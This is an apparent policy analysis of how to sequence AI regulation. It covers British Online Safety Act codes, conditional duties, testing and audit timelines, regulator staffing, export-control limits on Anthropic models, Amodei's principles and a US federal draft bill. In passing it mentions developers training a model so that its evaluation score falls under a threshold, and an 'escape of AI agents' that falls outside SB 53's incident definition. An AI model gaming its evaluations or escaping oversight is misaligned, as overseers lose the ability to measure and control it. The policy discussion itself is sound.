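The EU fixed a date for its high-risk AI rules and then had to move it. By contrast, the main duties in Britain's Online Safety Act could begin only after Ofcom, the communications regulator, had published codes of practice on how to meet them. The Act, which requires websites and apps to deal with illegal content and protect children from harmful material, became law in October 2023 and gave Ofcom eighteen months to produce the codes.

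Ofcom met the limit, publishing the codes on illegal content in December 2024 and those on children in April 2025. The duties on illegal content started on 17 March 2025, almost seventeen months after the Act became law, and the duties to protect children started on 25 July 2025, after twenty-one months. Platforms had codes explaining how to comply before the duties applied, but the public had to wait for protection. When riots spread through English towns in August 2024, partly because of false rumours on social media, the duties did not yet apply, so Ofcom could only write to platforms and urge them to act.

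Clear codes did not lead to unusually fast penalties. Ofcom soon opened investigations into dozens of sites, but it imposed its first fine in October 2025, seven months after the first duties began. Under the GDPR, France fined Google after eight months, while much of the guidance was still unsettled. Ofcom's first fine was £20,000, against the American message board 4chan, which had ignored a request for information and had already sued Ofcom in a US court. In December Ofcom fined a pornography company, AVS Group, £1 million over its age checks. The codes probably helped more with compliance, since Pornhub and other large pornography sites introduced age checks on the day the rules requiring them took effect. Ofcom could also fine them from that day, so the codes may not be the only reason they complied.

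For frontier AI, the useful part of the British design is the deadline on the regulator. The European Commission's plan to start the high-risk rules when standards were ready set a latest date for the rules to apply to firms, but no deadline for finishing the standards. Ofcom, however, was already established and had been preparing for years. A new AI agency given the same eighteen months would have to spend many of them hiring.

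In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) want some duties to wait until AI tools make compliance cheap. They say they are on opposite sides of the debate over regulation. Their example is a ban on exporting certain models that could help amateurs engineer a pathogen. The ban would take effect one month after the commerce secretary found that an automated test could identify such models with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each, at a price of at most $10,000 per model. The price limit would keep the test affordable for small developers.

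O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the main danger, that the dangerous capability may arrive before the cheap test. Leicht has other doubts about laws that take effect only when a condition is met. If the condition is vague, firms cannot plan for it, and if it is precise, developers can train a model so that its score doesn't meet it. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing on the day it passes. The proposal makes most sense for costly expert testing of smaller developers. It is weak for disclosure because, although O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to take over filing reports, a company that spends hundreds of millions on training can afford to write one now.

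### Which duties should come first

Most people who have studied the order would start with information. In 2023 two Washington research groups held workshops for supporters and sceptics of regulation. In their summary of the discussions, Toner and Fist called reporting to the government "shovel-ready" and compulsory testing premature, because nobody had agreed on a set of tests. Three years later Khan arrived at nearly the same order:

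- Public safety plans and reports could start soonest, because California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice already supply templates.
- Protection for whistleblowers is also easy to enact, since American financial law has worked examples.
- Incident reporting has the broadest support but needs a definition. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.
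- Outside audits and tests come last, because they need assessors and methods.

The argument for imposing these duties early is that the government learns from them. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that reducing uncertainty about the risks is arguably the main task of regulation for now. The legal researcher Bullock (2026) builds on this idea with a strategy called "radical optionality", in which governments collect information and hire experts now but hold off on restrictive rules until they know more.

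Others think this asks too little. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, because outsiders cannot tell whether companies follow even their own commitments (ARI, 2026). Experience with SB 53 supports this. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) points out that xAI complies with the law by publishing a bare, general framework, and nobody can make the company write a better one. Leicht adds a political objection, that campaigners who describe AI as an enormous danger and then ask for reporting requirements give politicians little reason to champion the cause.

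Early duties may also entrench the large companies or a bad definition. The GDPR briefly strengthened Google and Facebook against small advertising vendors. Information duties carry less of this risk if they cover only large developers, as most of SB 53's do. A bad definition is harder to avoid. Toner and Fist compare a threshold for AI models with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into small ones. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident has already failed to cover the best-known escape of AI agents, and only California's legislature can correct it, by passing another bill. An imperfect initial definition does less harm if a regulator can amend it each year after public comment.

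### Penalties with the duties or later

California courts have already considered this question. In 2020 the state's voters approved a stronger privacy law that created a new regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. The law required the agency to finish its rules by 1 July 2022 and begin enforcement on 1 July 2023, which would have given firms a year to adapt. The agency completed most of the rules on 29 March 2023, nine months late, and still planned to enforce them that July.

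The state's Chamber of Commerce sued. On 30 June 2023, the day before enforcement was due to begin, a judge in Sacramento postponed enforcement of the new rules until 29 March 2024, one year after the agency had finished them. The agency appealed, and on 9 February 2024 the appeal court reversed the decision because the law did not promise firms a year between final rules and enforcement. By then, all but seven weeks of the postponement had passed.

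The law fixed both dates but had no provision for the agency missing the first. Legislators can avoid such a lawsuit by separating two kinds of duty. Companies can publish safety plans and keep records as soon as the statute requires it, so penalties for failing to do so can start on a fixed date. For duties that depend on a regulator's rules, penalties can start a set number of months after the rules are final. The EU did not make this distinction when it gave developers of general-purpose models a year without penalties.

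### Staffing the regulator

Bullock argues for hiring staff before the duties they will enforce take effect, because expertise takes years to build and the state may need it suddenly. This looks wasteful to a finance ministry, since the staff have nothing to enforce yet. Bullock concedes that a libertarian may see a new agency as likely to look for things to regulate. Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small team in the Commerce Department that tests models by agreement with developers.

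Money alone would not be enough. Khan expects running tests to be cheap compared with hiring the few people who know how to design them, most of whom work for the companies being tested. An agency that recruits them needs rules on conflicts of interest, which OpenAI's plan does not mention. Khan also warns against giving CAISI responsibility for testing, standards, certification and research all at once, because all four are scientifically immature and need the same experts. OpenAI's plan would partly address this by making testing compulsory only once CAISI has the expertise and capacity.

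The AI Office in Brussels began enforcement with a few dozen staff. American legislators could avoid similar understaffing by funding a US agency a year before its first compulsory duty begins, or by limiting that duty to the five or so developers at the frontier.

### Who writes the interim standards

Until official standards exist, someone else will set the standards that apply. SB 53 leaves this to each company. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers under a federal regulator's supervision. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) accept this kind of body but worry about its funding. They compare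 it with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose using industry money for shared testing tools, but only money from neutral sources for defining "safe".

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the plan with the most explicit phases, would have the government set the standards. Each developer would first file its own safety framework. The regulator would then use those frameworks, its own tests and independent research to set minimum standards, which it would raise in later cycles. It could relax a technical requirement if the science improved, but it could never reduce the margin of safety. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

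Whoever measures a risk has great influence, even without writing the rules. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on measures of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Khan notes that whoever defines that benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. But companies know things the government doesn't, so excluding them would produce worse tests. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders check them and leaving the final wording to the public body.

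An interim standard can persist, as the European advertising industry's consent format did, so an expiry date would help. Nguyen and colleagues also want the new body to acknowledge that its early results carry only provisional confidence. They want it to certify a company's testing process and its continuous monitoring, because new versions of a model soon follow and a certificate for one version gives little assurance about the next.

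### Conduct in the gap and older models

A law whose duties apply before its penalties do should state whether a regulator may later punish violations from the period in between. The European Commission left this question open for the AI Act's staff literacy duty. California's privacy agency addressed a related problem with a rule that lets it consider, when deciding whether to investigate, how long a requirement had applied and whether the firm tried in good faith to comply. This gives firms a reason to start early without promising them immunity. It works only if evidence survives, so firms should have to keep test results and incident logs from the first day.

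Older models are a smaller problem for frontier AI than old products were for medical devices, because developers replace their best models within months. Even so, the EU's two-year exemption for general-purpose models released before August 2025 will cover much of the useful life of many of them. ARI's plan would avoid such an exemption by attaching duties to the use of a model, including use inside the company, whatever the model's release date. Models that anyone can download are the exception because, as Khan notes, once the weights are public, the developer can no longer observe incidents or recall the model.

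### Existing powers as a backstop

In June 2026 the US government restricted frontier models without a frontier AI law. Anthropic had developed models with unusual hacking abilities, and on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern sales of sensitive goods abroad, to forbid the company from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it had to withdraw the model for everyone. According to an October Lawfare analysis, the order covered Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the government let them return on 1 July. The analysis called the result a licensing system in practice.

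Bullock objects to how the government made the decision, improvising with powers designed for something else and giving the company no hearing. Bullock leaves open whether the decision itself was wise, since that depends on how serious the vulnerability was. ARI wrote afterwards that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Developers cannot prepare for criteria they have never seen. But the order took effect at once, while a new agency would have taken years to do the same. If a legislature removed such powers before building a replacement, the government would have none to use in an emergency.

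ARI proposes a written version in which named senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Congress could enact this before any testing standard exists, because a judge would decide each case on its facts. These decisions would be rare and varied, and Kaplow's argument favours settling the law's content late for decisions of that kind.

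According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Anthropic's confidential draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses almost the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. Even with exact thresholds, officials would have to estimate the damage before it happened, so most of the argument would be about the estimate.

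### Outside tests before release, step by step

Most plans require testing by outsiders, and this duty takes the most preparation. The table lists what the testing needs, and its last column compares each item with similar ones in other laws.

| What the duty needs | State in late 2026 | How long a similar part took |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of the covered developers | Thresholds exist in SB 53 and in several proposals | Little time if Congress copies one |
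| Access to the model before release | Developers grant it voluntarily | The EU could not compel access for a year |
| Testers | Small government teams and no certified private pool | 14 months from the first applications to the first approved EU device certifier |
| Agreed test methods | None, even for hacking and biological weapons | 41 months for the first AI Act standard |
| A result that counts as failing | Each developer sets its own | 17 months for New York City's hiring rules |
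| Power to block, with an appeal | Improvised under export controls | More than two years for California's privacy rules |
| A time limit, and a rule for missing it | Proposals disagree | Congress can write it into the statute |

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.6 in early summer and GPT-6 Astra in September. At that pace, it would release about a dozen major models while a standards body spent 41 months on its first standard. The standard's methods would be out of date by the time it was published unless the body revised them continuously.

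Several requirements could still bind developers from the first day. Congress could require the largest developers to announce a release thirty days ahead, give CAISI access to the model, publish their test results against thresholds they set themselves, and keep the records. CAISI would test for the risks it could and publish which ones it had not tested. The government has expertise in cyber and nuclear weapons, though Khan warns that clearances and data-sharing arrangements between agencies are missing. The regulator would set pass marks later, one risk at a time. Loss of control and self-improvement would probably come last, because there is no accepted way to measure either.

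The time limit needs as much care as the tests. In a simple example, CAISI has two teams that each need thirty days to test a model, and the law allows thirty days. Five developers submit three models a year each, fifteen in total, and the teams can test twenty-four, so the agency seems to have spare capacity. But if three developers submit in the same week, the third waits until day 30 for a team and gets its result on day 60. OpenAI's plan would let that developer release the model untested on day 30. Khan would prefer a limited extension, under which the developer waits until day 60. If the government could hold the model for as long as it liked, the developer would bear the delays caused by the agency's lack of staff. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer with a worrying model could also avoid testing by submitting it when the testers are busy.

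The testers could be public or private. Private assessors make sense when there are too many products for officials to check, as with medical devices. With about five frontier developers, Khan argues, government testers may be quicker to set up, and harder to capture because the company does not pay them. ARI agrees and would bring in private firms gradually. At first the government would do all the examinations. Once an official certified that there were enough accredited firms for a particular risk, each developer would also choose one of them to examine that risk. In the last phase the developer would choose one firm and the government would assign another, and the government would permanently keep a share of the work. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would instead have government and industry build up independent evaluators alongside the duties. Europe's experience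 with device certifiers favours ARI's order, because certifiers cannot start work as soon as a law creates demand for them.

### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to moderate the pace of the whole industry. Stanton (2026) reports the details in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei did not list the principles in order of readiness, but they differ a great deal in what it would take to implement them.

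A requirement to assess risks could take effect immediately. Developers would have to complete an assessment whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and large developers already document most of the information needed. Amodei would also require developers to disclose serious incidents, which again raises the problem of defining what counts.

Evaluators who work inside companies, with access close to an employee's, do not need finished test methods because they observe what the company does. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. Placing four in each of five companies would take twenty people, a small number even for a new agency, though CAISI would be competing for the same people. A law would still have to specify who selects the evaluators, who pays them and whom they may tell about what they see.

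Testing by agencies or licensed firms, with power to block releases and internal use, can't begin until most of the parts in the table are in place. Amodei wants "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions, so that process would have to exist before the power to block does, the reverse of the order in June.

The speed limit could be a waiting period, Stanton reports, during which a much stronger model would be barred from helping to build its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training before letting a model do such research. Inspectors can easily count days, but deciding which models are "significantly" more capable is harder because it requires a measure of capability. Congress could start with a short wait for every new frontier model, then lengthen it for stronger ones once a measure exists. O'Keefe and Frazier note that AI cannot reduce the burden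 of a compulsory wait, even as tools improve.

A rule limiting how fast the whole industry may advance is the least ready, because it needs a common measure of capability, data from every company, and somebody with the authority to slow them all down.

Anthropic has an interest in these rules because it has already paid for some of the practices, and a law would make its competitors pay too. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier proposal, from June, covered only developers that had trained a model with more than 10^25 calculations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on research. That spares small firms. Amodei's reason for making the rules compulsory is still sound, since one careless company can endanger people however well the others behave. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's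 own standards "woefully inadequate" but agrees with Amodei that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even when they comply with the new rules.

### The federal draft bill

The most developed bill in Congress takes a different approach to state law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte called it a step towards a clear federal framework that promotes innovation and protects Americans, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would turn CAISI into a regulator with $100 million a year. Developers would publish safety plans and report incidents much as they do under SB 53, and private auditors licensed by CAISI would check them every six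 months. In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

The draft's sequencing has strengths. Its reporting duties copy a state law that already works, so they could start soon. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for safety plans, which California cannot do. CAISI would write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of bad auditors. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write rules for them. Auditors there would compete for business from the companies they check, and Bullock expects the least demanding to win.

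State enforcement could end before federal audits begin. Khan raised this concern about OpenAI's plan, which would displace state laws once a federal framework is "in place" but doesn't make clear whether that means enacted or working. The draft bill carries the same risk. New York City needed 17 months to write its hiring rules, and Europe took 14 months from the first applications to the first approved device certifier. If CAISI took as long over each step, the first auditor would start work after 31 months, five months before the ban on state laws expired. Commerce might finish sooner, because it has more experience writing complex rules than a city department and there are fewer AI companies than device makers. Even so, the public would lose working state laws in return for audits that might not start until the ban had nearly expired.

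Bullock's main objection is that the ban is too broad. Courts would probably judge a state law by its practical effect rather than its label, so the ban would almost certainly cover more than the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also cover a Texas law against building systems to produce child abuse material and the lighter statute with which Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination. It would also block laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029, when the risks may be clearer. Bullock would accept replacing state safety laws with equivalent federal ones and calls the draft the best federal framework so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written.

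Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release (*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, members of both parties introduced a narrower House bill with the audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. One academic told Stanton that President Trump would veto any regulation they passed, while another thought Republicans might now cooperate on safety.

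Congress could close the gap by changing when federal law replaces state law. Under ARI's plan, compliance with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only where the federal duty covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. If the draft bill adopted this rule, its reporting duties would replace California's soon after they began, while Illinois's audit requirement would stay in force until CAISI had licensed auditors. Companies would face two sets of rules for a while and would probably sue over which duties are equivalent, but the state requirement would bind them until a court decided.
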